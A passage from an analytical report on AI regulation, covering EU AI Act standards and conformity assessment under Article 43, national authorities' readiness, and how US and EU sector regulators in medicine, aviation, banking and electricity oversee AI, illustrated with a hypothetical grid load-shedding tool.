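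In between, IVOs will probably avoid the calculation. Their reports do not have to estimate a model's benefits, and the bill requires technical qualifications rather than economic ones. An IVO would most likely run the benchmarks in its approved plan and treat a good result as proof of acceptable levels. It would then be checking against a standard, of which it was the main author, rather than against adequate safety. Two IVOs could also hold licences for different plans and reach different verdicts on developers with the same safeguards.

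None of this would help the grid operator much, because an IVO that assesses only catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it, could find a developer's safeguards adequate without considering electricity.

### Who writes the European standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards. For high-risk AI, these come mainly from a committee called CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries, some outside the EU. They set up JTC 21 in 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. National bodies nominate experts, who draft the texts in working groups. Most work for companies, consultancies, universities or public agencies, which usually pay for their time. The experts look for consensus, and the national bodies then vote.

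In 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. The committee missed that date, partly because existing international standards mostly deal with risks to the organisation that uses AI, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts, and let a standard be published after one successful national vote instead of two. They adopted EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems, in July 2026, more than fourteen months after the original deadline. By then legislators had postponed the Act's rules for uses such as grid control from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because the standards were not ready.

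Following a standard is voluntary. But once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise with evidence. The grid vendor could use its own method instead, but would then have to convince the authority that the method meets the law.

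Critics object that committees of experts end up making political decisions. Under the Act, a provider must reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", and its system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It takes a value judgment to decide how many wrong disconnections are acceptable, or whether a hospital should come before a street with three people on home ventilators. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, and the EU funds some of them, but they have no vote and can seldom spare somebody for years of meetings. The faster procedure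 of October 2025 made this worse by removing one of the stages at which outsiders could have influenced the text.

Defenders of the system reply that elected legislators wrote the requirements and the committee only fills in the technical detail. The Commission checks each standard before citing it, and a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it. If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Companies also employ most of the people who know how these systems fail, so a committee without those people might write tests that are impossible to run or easy to cheat.

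The reply is convincing about methods of measurement, since engineers from competing vendors are probably the best people to decide how to simulate a damaged sensor or what counts as one disturbance. The reply is much weaker about acceptable levels, because knowing how a grid tool fails doesn't qualify anyone to decide which customers may lose power. Standards committees often avoid such decisions by writing procedures instead of limits, as EN 18286 mostly does. The vendor then sets and documents its own limit, so an auditor who checks the tool against the standard is again checking the vendor's plan.

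It would be better for the committee to define how to count wrong disconnections and for an energy regulator to set the maximum allowed, much as governments set the limits for automated cars in UN Regulation 157. The regulator would then have to publish a number greater than zero and defend it if a wrong disconnection cut power to a hospital.

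## Who assesses high-risk AI under European Union law

In the EU, the vendor of the grid tool would assess its own product. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells a high-risk AI system or puts it into service, and providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure do this assessment themselves. A company that sells face recognition may have to hire an outside assessor, and so may a manufacturer that uses AI to monitor the flame in a gas boiler.

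### The three routes in Article 43

Article 43 of the Act chooses the assessor according to why a system is high-risk.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III) | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Annex VII or Annex VI |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider | Annex VI |
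| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, medical devices and gas appliances | Usually a notified body, sometimes the manufacturer | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII |

If a system belongs in both Annex III and a Section A product law, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

Providers of biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions, cannot yet choose in practice to assess their own systems. To do so, they need harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data and human oversight. According to the European Parliament, the only harmonised standard by October 2026 was still EN 18286, which covers quality management.

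Under Annex VI, called "internal control", the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The people who built the system can do these checks, and the provider has to send the assessment to an authority only if one asks.

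**Annex VII** gives the work to a notified body, which the provider chooses and pays:

1. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system.
2. It examines the technical documentation and, where necessary, the data used for training and testing.
3. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If nothing else settles the question, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters.
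4. It issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. If the training data were at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.
5. It returns for periodic audits and may test the system again.

The third step could be difficult for a product built on another company's model, because the provider has no parameters to hand over.

The product laws mostly use a common set of procedures, labelled Module A to Module H. Under Module A, the manufacturer checks everything itself. Under Module B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen, and another module then covers production. Under Module H, the notified body approves and audits the company's quality system. Annex VII closely resembles Module H1, which adds an examination of the design to Module H. However, Jacobs and colleagues found that among the product laws, only those on lifts and cableways include H1. The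 medical device laws have their own procedures.

### The grid tool, from declaration to market surveillance

Suppose the vendor finishes its tool in early 2028, just after the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. To assess it, the vendor needs information about the model inside, which only the frontier developer has. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, now expressly requires a company supplying an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Authorities can fine companies that break this duty. A small vendor may still find it hard to get a useful agreement from a developer with millions of customers.

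If the vendor decides that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. Signing makes the vendor legally responsible for the claim. The vendor also adds the CE mark and registers the tool. Most Annex III systems go into an EU database, but those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

The CE mark can mislead a buyer here. If a notified body assessed the product, that body's identification number follows the mark. The grid tool's mark has no number, so an operator can tell that the vendor did its own assessment. At this stage no public authority has approved the tool, and the operator may be the first outsider to test it.

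Suppose that during a storm the tool recommends disconnecting a street where somebody depends on a home ventilator, the engineer approves, and the person dies. Once the vendor knows of the death and suspects that the tool caused it, the vendor must report to the market surveillance authority within ten days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

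This authority is the first public body in the story that can stop the vendor. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, such authorities can examine documents, data sets and source code, and monitor providers remotely. If they cannot get information about the underlying model, they can ask the Commission's AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

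If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can give the vendor up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the vendor fails to act, the authority can ban the tool from the national market. It can also fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although for smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two. The authority can also order measures against a tool that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

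The authority can investigate on its own initiative before any accident happens, and anyone can send it a complaint. But people have little reason to complain about a load-shedding tool that has never been used in a severe storm. If an authority inspected 5% of registered tools each year, chosen at random, a tool with a hidden flaw would have an 86% chance of going three years without an inspection.

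### Who decides what

| Body | What it decides | Its role for the grid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whether its system is high-risk and, under internal control, whether it complies | Makes every decision before sale |
| Notified body | Whether to issue, suspend or withdraw a certificate | None |
| Accreditation body | Whether an assessor is competent and impartial | None, unless the vendor hires an accredited certifier voluntarily |
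| Notifying authority | Whether an assessor can become, and remain, a notified body | None |
| Market surveillance authority | Whether to order correction, withdrawal or recall, and whether to fine | Can overrule the vendor after sale |
| AI Office | How to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and for certain systems | Supervises the developer's model but not the vendor's tool |

An assessor needs approval before it can start work as a notified body. It applies to the notifying authority in its own country, usually with an accreditation certificate as evidence of competence. If the authority is satisfied, it informs the Commission and the other member states. This official message is called a notification, according to *Notification*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months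 if the assessor isn't accredited.

An assessor's approval covers only particular kinds of AI. The 2026 amendment added codes to specify them, with one set for types of product, another for biometrics and a third for the technology, such as image processing or generative AI. An assessor approved for medical scanners is therefore not automatically allowed to assess a lift controlled by a language model.

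The list has no code for critical infrastructure, so a grid vendor that wanted a notified body to assess its tool under the AI Act could not get that assessment. It could hire an ordinary certifier, and its customers might value the certificate, but the vendor would still have to carry out the legal assessment and sign the declaration itself.

### Products that escape the rules

Jacobs and colleagues published their analysis of Article 43 in July 2026, in their own names rather than on behalf of the German accreditation body. They compared the procedures in each product law with those in the AI Act and found two main weaknesses in the product route.

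AI that serves as a safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the law governing that product requires a third party to assess the product. If the law lets the manufacturer assess the product alone, the high-risk requirements do not apply to the AI, however much damage it could do.

Jacobs and colleagues' most serious example is a medical device made for a single patient. Software that guides treatment, and whose errors could kill, would normally belong to the highest risk class and need assessment by a notified body. If the software is custom-made and not part of an implant, the medical device law waives this assessment, so the AI in it doesn't count as high-risk. The law has other safeguards for such devices, but they were not designed for machine-learning software. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators overlooked this case and should correct it urgently.

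Legislators sorted most of these products into risk classes before the products used machine learning. A product that was safe enough for self-assessment with a simple switch may not be safe enough with a neural network, but adding the network generally doesn't change its class. The AI Act's preamble states that product laws don't deal with risks specific to AI.

Manufacturers of some toys, boats and machines can avoid an outside check by a notified body if they follow the relevant harmonised standards. Read literally, the original AI Act might have meant that AI in such products was never high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued against this reading because Article 43 also specifies which AI standards these manufacturers must apply, which would be pointless if the rules didn't cover them. The European Union's amendment supports their view by treating a product as high-risk even if its manufacturer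 uses standards to avoid a notified body. The manufacturer can use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards don't exist yet, so few manufacturers could use the option today.

Custom-made devices are still exempt after the amendment. Legislators also narrowed the high-risk category slightly. If a product needs an outside check only because of an issue such as radio interference, that check no longer makes its AI high-risk. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can lift the matching AI Act requirements for those products.

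### Procedures that skip the quality system

The other weakness Jacobs and colleagues found is in what the assessor examines. The manufacturer of the gas boiler with AI in its flame monitor may choose a procedure in which a notified body examines the design and then checks finished boilers. In the original Act, the notified body also had to examine the AI's technical documentation, but nobody outside the company had to examine how it would detect that the model was getting worse or how it tested updates.

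The Commission proposed to correct this in 2025 by adding an audit of the quality system to every product assessment. It also proposed deleting the parts of Annex VII that let a notified body examine the technical documentation and test the AI. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite problem, because under Module H an assessor might audit the company without examining its AI.

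The final amendment avoids that mistake. The new Article 43(3) adds the audit of the quality system, with periodic follow-up, and keeps the technical checks, including the right to demand the trained model as a last resort. Jacobs and colleagues' article appeared a week before the amendment reached the Official Journal and discusses only the proposal, so their criticism is out of date for products that remain in Section A, which no longer includes machinery.

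### What happened to machinery

The EU's newer machinery law, Regulation 2023/1230, handles the classification problem best. It always requires an outside assessment for machines and components in which "self-evolving" machine learning performs a safety function. This makes the AI high-risk under the AI Act too, whatever the machine's risk class would have been without it. Jacobs and colleagues call this a workaround and note that most other product laws have nothing similar. However, a manufacturer could argue that a model isn't self-evolving if it stops learning before it leaves the factory.

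The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 43, do not apply directly. Manufacturers had complained about following two overlapping laws. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery law, including rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

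Self-evolving safety components still need an outside check, because machinery law has always required one. But machinery is no longer guaranteed the new audit of the quality system that other products have just gained. The amendment tells the Commission to change the safety requirements but doesn't mention changing the assessment procedures, so manufacturers of these machines can still choose between an examination of the design, a check of each individual machine and Module H. A manufacturer that chose either of the first two could have a legal duty to run a quality system for its AI that no notified body ever audits. If it chose Module H, the notified body would audit the quality system but might not test the AI. The Commission could still reduce this risk through the wording of the new requirements.

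### When the Commission is responsible for the assessment

The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing a narrow range of systems before sale. A system must meet two conditions to fall within that range.

The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group built both the system and the general-purpose model under it. There are four exceptions: regulated products, critical infrastructure, certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions, and AI for the administration of justice. The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

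The second condition is that the system is high-risk and Article 43 requires a third party to assess it. The Act requires this only for biometrics and some products, and the exception for products removes most of those, so the condition applies almost only to biometrics. For example, a frontier developer might sell software that recognises customers' emotions and is built on its own model. The harmonised standards do not exist yet, but once they do, the developer could apply them and assess the software itself, and the Commission would have no role in assessing it.

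The Commission wouldn't run the tests either. Under the European Union's amendment, it "shall entrust" them to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which the provider pays directly. If a notified body does the testing badly, the Commission can withdraw the work at once. The main change for providers is therefore that the notified body answers to the Commission.

The grid tool meets neither condition. Even if the frontier developer built and sold its own grid tool, a national authority would supervise it. Under the amendment's preamble, national authorities should keep responsibility in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. This is reasonable for electricity, because a national authority can more easily draw on people who know the local grid. But if the developer sold the tool in ten countries, ten authorities might each have to discover the same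 flaw, although they must inform one another about the measures they take.

The AI Office can still act against the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Those staff have to keep up with every major developer in the world, so they are unlikely to spend much time on how a model behaves in a control room.

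### How ready the authorities and assessors are

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the grid tool, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed the postponement on late standards and on member states that had been slow to set up their authorities.

Each EU member state was supposed to designate a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, listed nine states that had designated both, twelve that had partly done so or had a plan, and six that had designated neither, including Belgium, Austria and Greece.

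Germany now has a law, in force since 29 July 2026, that names its authorities under the AI Act and gives the Bundesnetzagentur a central role, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). This agency also regulates Germany's electricity networks, so a grid vendor there would deal with people who understand load shedding. Finland has included its Energy Authority among the supervisors. Italy's main authority is the national cybersecurity agency, which may know more about cyberattacks than about electricity grids.

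The count of nine may be too high. The tracker lists Denmark as finished on the basis of a 2025 law, but the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had not yet designated who would carry out national supervision. The two sources may be referring to different duties under the Act.

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act is less clear, but it's probably very small. States without a notifying authority can't designate any, and the codes that define what each body may assess became law only in July 2026. Team-NB, the association of Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, wrote shortly before the amendment's final adoption that designation could perhaps begin in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess all the medical AI that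 needs a certificate by August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and predicts that the AI Act will fail for medical devices if policy doesn't change.

Team-NB's members earn fees from these assessments and would benefit from an easier designation procedure, so they have a reason to describe the present one as unworkable. But the dates Team-NB relies on are easy to check, and legislators shared some of the concern. The amendment lets an assessor reuse documents from earlier designations and make a single application under the AI Act and a product law, where that product law provides for one.

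It also contains a temporary rule for existing notified bodies. A body that already assesses lifts or medical devices can assess the AI in them without a new designation, provided an authority has already checked certain points, including its independence and technical competence. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

It is uncertain whether these bodies can still assess AI after that date. The preamble says they can do so for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end in late January 2028. The article sets a deadline for applying but doesn't say that the power ends then. On the stricter reading, a body whose application was still pending would have to stop work six months before the rules for products begin, when manufacturers most needed it. The Commission could easily prevent this by stating in guidance that a pending application is enough, though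 only the Court of Justice could give a binding answer.

### Should infrastructure vendors assess themselves?

In the preamble to the original Act, legislators wrote that it was appropriate to limit outside assessment of stand-alone AI "at least in an initial phase", because the existing certifiers knew product safety and stand-alone AI posed different risks. The Commission had argued in its 2021 proposal that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that internal checks could work if authorities enforced the rules strictly afterwards.

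The point about expertise still holds. If 300 infrastructure systems needed an outside assessment in the same year, and each occupied a team of three for two months, Europe would need 150 specialists who understood both machine learning and grids, waterworks or road traffic, even before any reassessments after updates. Without them, vendors would have to wait, or assessors would send people who could check the paperwork but not the tool. An unqualified assessor's certificate could be worse than none, because the operator might rely on it and skip its own tests.

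Infrastructure operators are also better able than consumers to test the AI they buy. A parent can't test a toy's software, but a grid operator employs engineers, has records of past disturbances and can refuse to buy a tool that fails on them. A good trial by the operator may reveal more than a notified body would find in the vendor's documents. But the operator needs enough staff and bargaining power, which a national grid company is more likely to have than a small water utility.

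Critics such as Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control involves no third party and requires the vendor to assess its quality system only once. Under Annex VII, however, the notified body returns for further audits. The vendor does have to monitor its tool after sale, but nobody regularly checks that it does, which is a serious omission for software that changes several times a year.

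The vendor already defines its tool's purpose and sets its own limit on wrong disconnections. Self-assessment also lets it judge whether the tool stays within that limit. Because its sales depend on these decisions, a vendor could make each of them honestly and still be too optimistic every time.

The EU's plan relies on strict enforcement to make up for this, but enforcement works best for failures that are frequent and reversible. If a CV-screening tool rejects good candidates, people complain, and the authority can order a correction before the tool has done most of its harm. A load-shedding tool might make its first visible mistake during the worst storm in ten years, and the authority could recall it only after the blackout. Some countries still have no authority that could order a recall.

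The outcome is also hard to defend as a ranking of risks. A notified body has to check the AI that monitors the flame in one household's boiler, but not the AI that determines which thousands of households lose their heating in a cold spell. This difference has more to do with history than with danger, because gas appliances had certifiers long before they had AI, while grid control software had none.

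An outside assessor could test the finished tool on disturbances that the vendor hadn't seen, which the vendor can't do itself, though the assessor could still miss a flaw that many tools share.

The Commission can introduce a check by notified bodies without new legislation. Article 43(6) of the Act lets it extend all or part of Annex VII to critical infrastructure and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The European Parliament and the member states can object. The Commission would also have to add a code for infrastructure to the list so that notified bodies could apply for the work.

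It would make sense to start with outside tests of tools that can directly cut off supply, and to leave full audits of the quality system until there are enough qualified assessors. The Commission will need evidence about internal control to justify even this first step. Market surveillance authorities could start collecting that evidence in December 2027 by repeating a sample of vendors' tests and publishing how often their results differed from the vendors'.

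## Which regulators decide in medicine, aviation, banking, energy and transport

The grid operator answers to an energy regulator as well as to the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Hospitals, airlines and banks also have their own regulators, and laws that long predate AI often let them decide whether a company may use it. In medicine and aviation, the regulator approves a product before anybody uses it. Bank and energy regulators supervise the company that runs the service and mostly let it choose its own software. California gives companies a permit to run driverless cars, and can narrow or suspend the permit when something goes wrong.

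| Sector | Who decides, and under which law | What they assess | Role of private assessors | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A device, for a stated use | Review some lower-risk applications, but the FDA decides | Over 1,600 AI devices on the FDA's list |
| Aircraft, EU | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA); Regulation 2018/1139 | The aircraft's design and the company behind it | Industry committees draft technical standards | Proposed rules, with the most critical uses left out at first |
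| Aircraft, US | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); Title 49 of the US Code | The same | The same, and manufacturers' staff make some findings for the FAA | Decisions case by case |
| Banks, US | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC; banking laws | How the bank manages its risks | Optional | New guidance that leaves out generative AI |
| Technology suppliers to finance, EU | European financial supervisors; Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The supplier's security and reliability | Optional | Direct oversight of suppliers that supervisors name as critical |
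| Electricity grid, US | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC; Federal Power Act | Whether the operator follows reliability standards | NERC is itself a private non-profit body | No certificate for AI |
| Nuclear power, US | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC); Atomic Energy Act | The plant and changes to it | Utilities and contractors audit suppliers | No certificate for AI |
| Driverless cars, California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV); Vehicle Code section 38750 | A company's cars, under stated driving conditions | None required | Waymo barred from freeways |

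### Approval before use: medical devices

The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device, and asks for more evidence as the risk rises:

- Most low-risk devices need no review before sale.
- For most medium-risk devices, the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Most AI devices have taken this route, known as 510(k).
- A new kind of device with no such predecessor can go through a separate review, called De Novo, if its risk is low or moderate.
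- The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical data.

The FDA assesses a medical AI device for a stated use, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans so that a specialist looks at them sooner. In the EU, a private notified body would usually certify the same product.

Comparing a device with its predecessor saves time, but small losses can add up. If a stroke detector finds 90% of strokes and each of five successors finds two percentage points fewer than the one before, the fifth will find 80%. An FDA reviewer may well object before then, but the law doesn't require a comparison with the best detector available.

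The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, from 1,451 a year earlier. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), none of them used generative AI or a large language model. No rule excludes such devices, but the FDA hasn't settled what evidence it would want. A manufacturer can check a stroke detector, which gives one of a few possible answers, against a specialist's diagnosis, but this is harder with a chatbot that discusses symptoms because it can give any answer.

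On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. The paper covers risk assessment, evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper also considers foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on) and AI agents. The FDA is asking for comments and the paper sets no requirements. Even the final guidance on ordinary AI software is only on the FDA's "B-list" of topics it will finish if it has the resources.

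After the FDA authorises a device, the manufacturer needs a new review for any significant change that the agency didn't agree to in advance. A manufacturer whose device relies on somebody else's model can't follow this rule if the developer replaces the model without telling it. The FDA requires makers of finished devices to follow its quality rules but only encourages component suppliers to do so, so the agency would normally have to deal with the developer through the manufacturer.

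Much hospital software never reaches the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency regulates only a subset of health-care AI as devices, and that hospitals also use AI for financial and administrative work. A tool for scheduling appointments, for example, isn't a device. The FDA doesn't license hospitals, so it would probably never learn that a hospital had started using such a tool for triage.

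### Approval before use: aircraft

Aviation regulators have the strictest rules for AI of any sector here, partly because the safety they require is impractical to demonstrate through testing alone. For large passenger aircraft, they expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To support that rate with 95% confidence through such testing, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 25,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 40 years to collect them.

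Manufacturers of ordinary flight software rely mainly on showing how they built it. They write down what the software must do, link every part of the code to one of those requirements, and test until their tests have run all of it. The required thoroughness depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to D, where failure would have minor effects.

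Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this method doesn't work for neural networks. A network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody writes a full set of requirements for it, and nobody can link a particular number inside the network to a requirement. The usual check that tests have exercised all the code also becomes meaningless, because almost any input activates the whole network, so a single test can score 100%.

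EASA requires "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the training process. The manufacturer has to show that the training data covers the conditions in which the system will work, that the network performs well on separate data, and that it still does so on the aircraft's own computer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that learned from labelled examples before installation, and will not accept AI in components at levels A or B. This excludes networks that keep learning in flight and those whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

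EASA also classifies AI by how much it relies on human involvement. At Level 1 the AI assists a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it can act with little or no human involvement. In November 2025 the agency responded to the AI Act by proposing its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reported that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation.

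A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June, which is not law, goes further and explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, reports that EASA thinks no one can certify artificial general intelligence today, and that the agency would allow language models only under strict limits on how critical their task is. The draft would also allow an assurance level one step lower for a system that makes flying safer overall, unless a failure could be catastrophic. This is sensible, since a warning system that prevents crashes can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. But the manufacturer would have to prove the benefit before the system had much of a track record.

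The FAA starts from individual applications instead of general rules. Its best-known case is a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower calculation. Collins chose a level D function, meaning that a bad recommendation would have only minor effects. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results. The two then agreed in writing on how this evidence would satisfy the existing airworthiness rules.

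The FAA has no fixed list of forbidden uses, but its roadmap starts with low-criticality functions and with "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies. The agency does support research on harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines runway-alignment AI at the highest assurance level, though it carries a notice that it isn't FAA policy.

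Both agencies are waiting for a joint industry standard, ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European committee helping to write it, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for the two higher levels.

An energy regulator that copied the aviation approach would probably refuse the grid tool until the vendor could freeze the model inside it. A wrong recommendation could black out a region, which would rank near the top of any severity scale, and the developer can replace the model at any time. Refusing the tool might also deprive the grid of something that, on average, sheds load better than tired engineers do.

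### Supervision without a certificate: banks

US regulators examine how a bank manages its models, but the bank does not need a certificate or prior approval for the software it uses to score borrowers. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC (which insures deposits) and the OCC (which regulates national banks) replaced the guidance that banks had followed since 2011.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a careful bank keeps an inventory of its models, has people with enough expertise and independence challenge each important one, and compares the models' predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 3% do, the bank should find out why and correct it. The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did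 not require them to validate their models every year.

The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a decades-old kind of statistical scorecard but not a language model that helps to approve loans. The agencies expect a bank's general risk management to cover the excluded systems.

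This gap could soon matter more. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the OCC expects banks to consider using more generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that regulators were questioning banks about AI but not yet telling them what to do.

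Even without enforceable standards, regulators can act against a bank for breaking the law or for unsafe practices that result from poor control of its models, and a bank can't operate without its charter. Supervisors talk to large banks throughout the year, so they can ask about a new tool long before an annual audit would reach it. But a supervisor with wide discretion can also do nothing, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has looked, since a bank's customers never see a certificate or a published finding about the software used to refuse them a loan.

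Models bought from vendors are harder to examine. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methods, and recommends that the bank learn how the product works and monitor its results. Results for a credit score come in steadily, but a bank might have to wait ten years for results from a model that looks for signs of a financial crisis.

### Oversight of suppliers to European finance

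The EU has gone further than the US by giving financial supervisors direct oversight of some technology suppliers. DORA has applied since January 2025. It covers digital services that suppliers provide to financial companies on an ongoing basis, which would include access to an AI model over the internet. It works as follows:

1. Every bank, insurer and investment firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and makes it available to its supervisor.
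2. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, use the registers to find suppliers on which many important firms depend and which would be hard to replace. They designate those suppliers as critical.
3. One of the three authorities becomes the "lead overseer" of each critical supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations.
4. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or to explain why not.
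5. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial companies to suspend or end their use of the service.

The lead overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection. The fine can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. A company with an annual turnover of $36.5 billion would face up to $1 million a day, or roughly $180 million in all. The overseer can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, so it has to rely on the threat of the supplier losing European banks as customers.

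The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models, but later lists may include some that do as banks rely on them more directly. Many banks already use AI models through the big cloud companies, so a lead overseer could ask how a cloud company controls changes to the models it hosts.

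Under DORA, the lead overseer examines a supplier's security, continuity of service and subcontractors, but not whether its model's answers are correct. It could therefore have no concerns about a secure, always available model that misjudges who can repay a loan. Under the AI Act, the provider itself checks the accuracy of those judgments.

DORA's registers may be its most useful feature because supervisors can use them to map which financial firms depend on which technology providers before anything fails. No energy regulator has a comparable list of the AI models used in grid software.

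### Supervision without a certificate: grids and nuclear plants

No organization in the US or the EU certifies the AI that recommends which customers a grid operator should disconnect. In the EU the vendor assesses its own tool, and in the US no federal law requires the vendor to do so.

American grid operators must follow reliability standards written by NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and approved by FERC, the federal energy regulator. Regional bodies working for NERC audit the main operators at least once every three years, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. One standard requires operators to plan for manually cutting power to some customers in an emergency, and to avoid as far as possible the circuits that serve critical customers. If an AI tool recommended the wrong circuits and an engineer followed it, NERC would take up any violation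 with the operator, regardless of who built the tool.

NERC also requires engineers to pass its exam before they can run a transmission control room in real time, and it certifies companies before they can take on that role. But a certified engineer at a certified company may still approve recommendations from software that no outsider has tested.

NERC's cybersecurity standards come closest to providing a check on the tool. They require utilities to record which software versions run on their important control systems, and to test changes to the most critical systems before relying on them. A new version of the model would be such a change if the vendor installed it on the utility's own computers, but if the tool reaches the model through the developer's online interface, the utility may not know that the model has changed.

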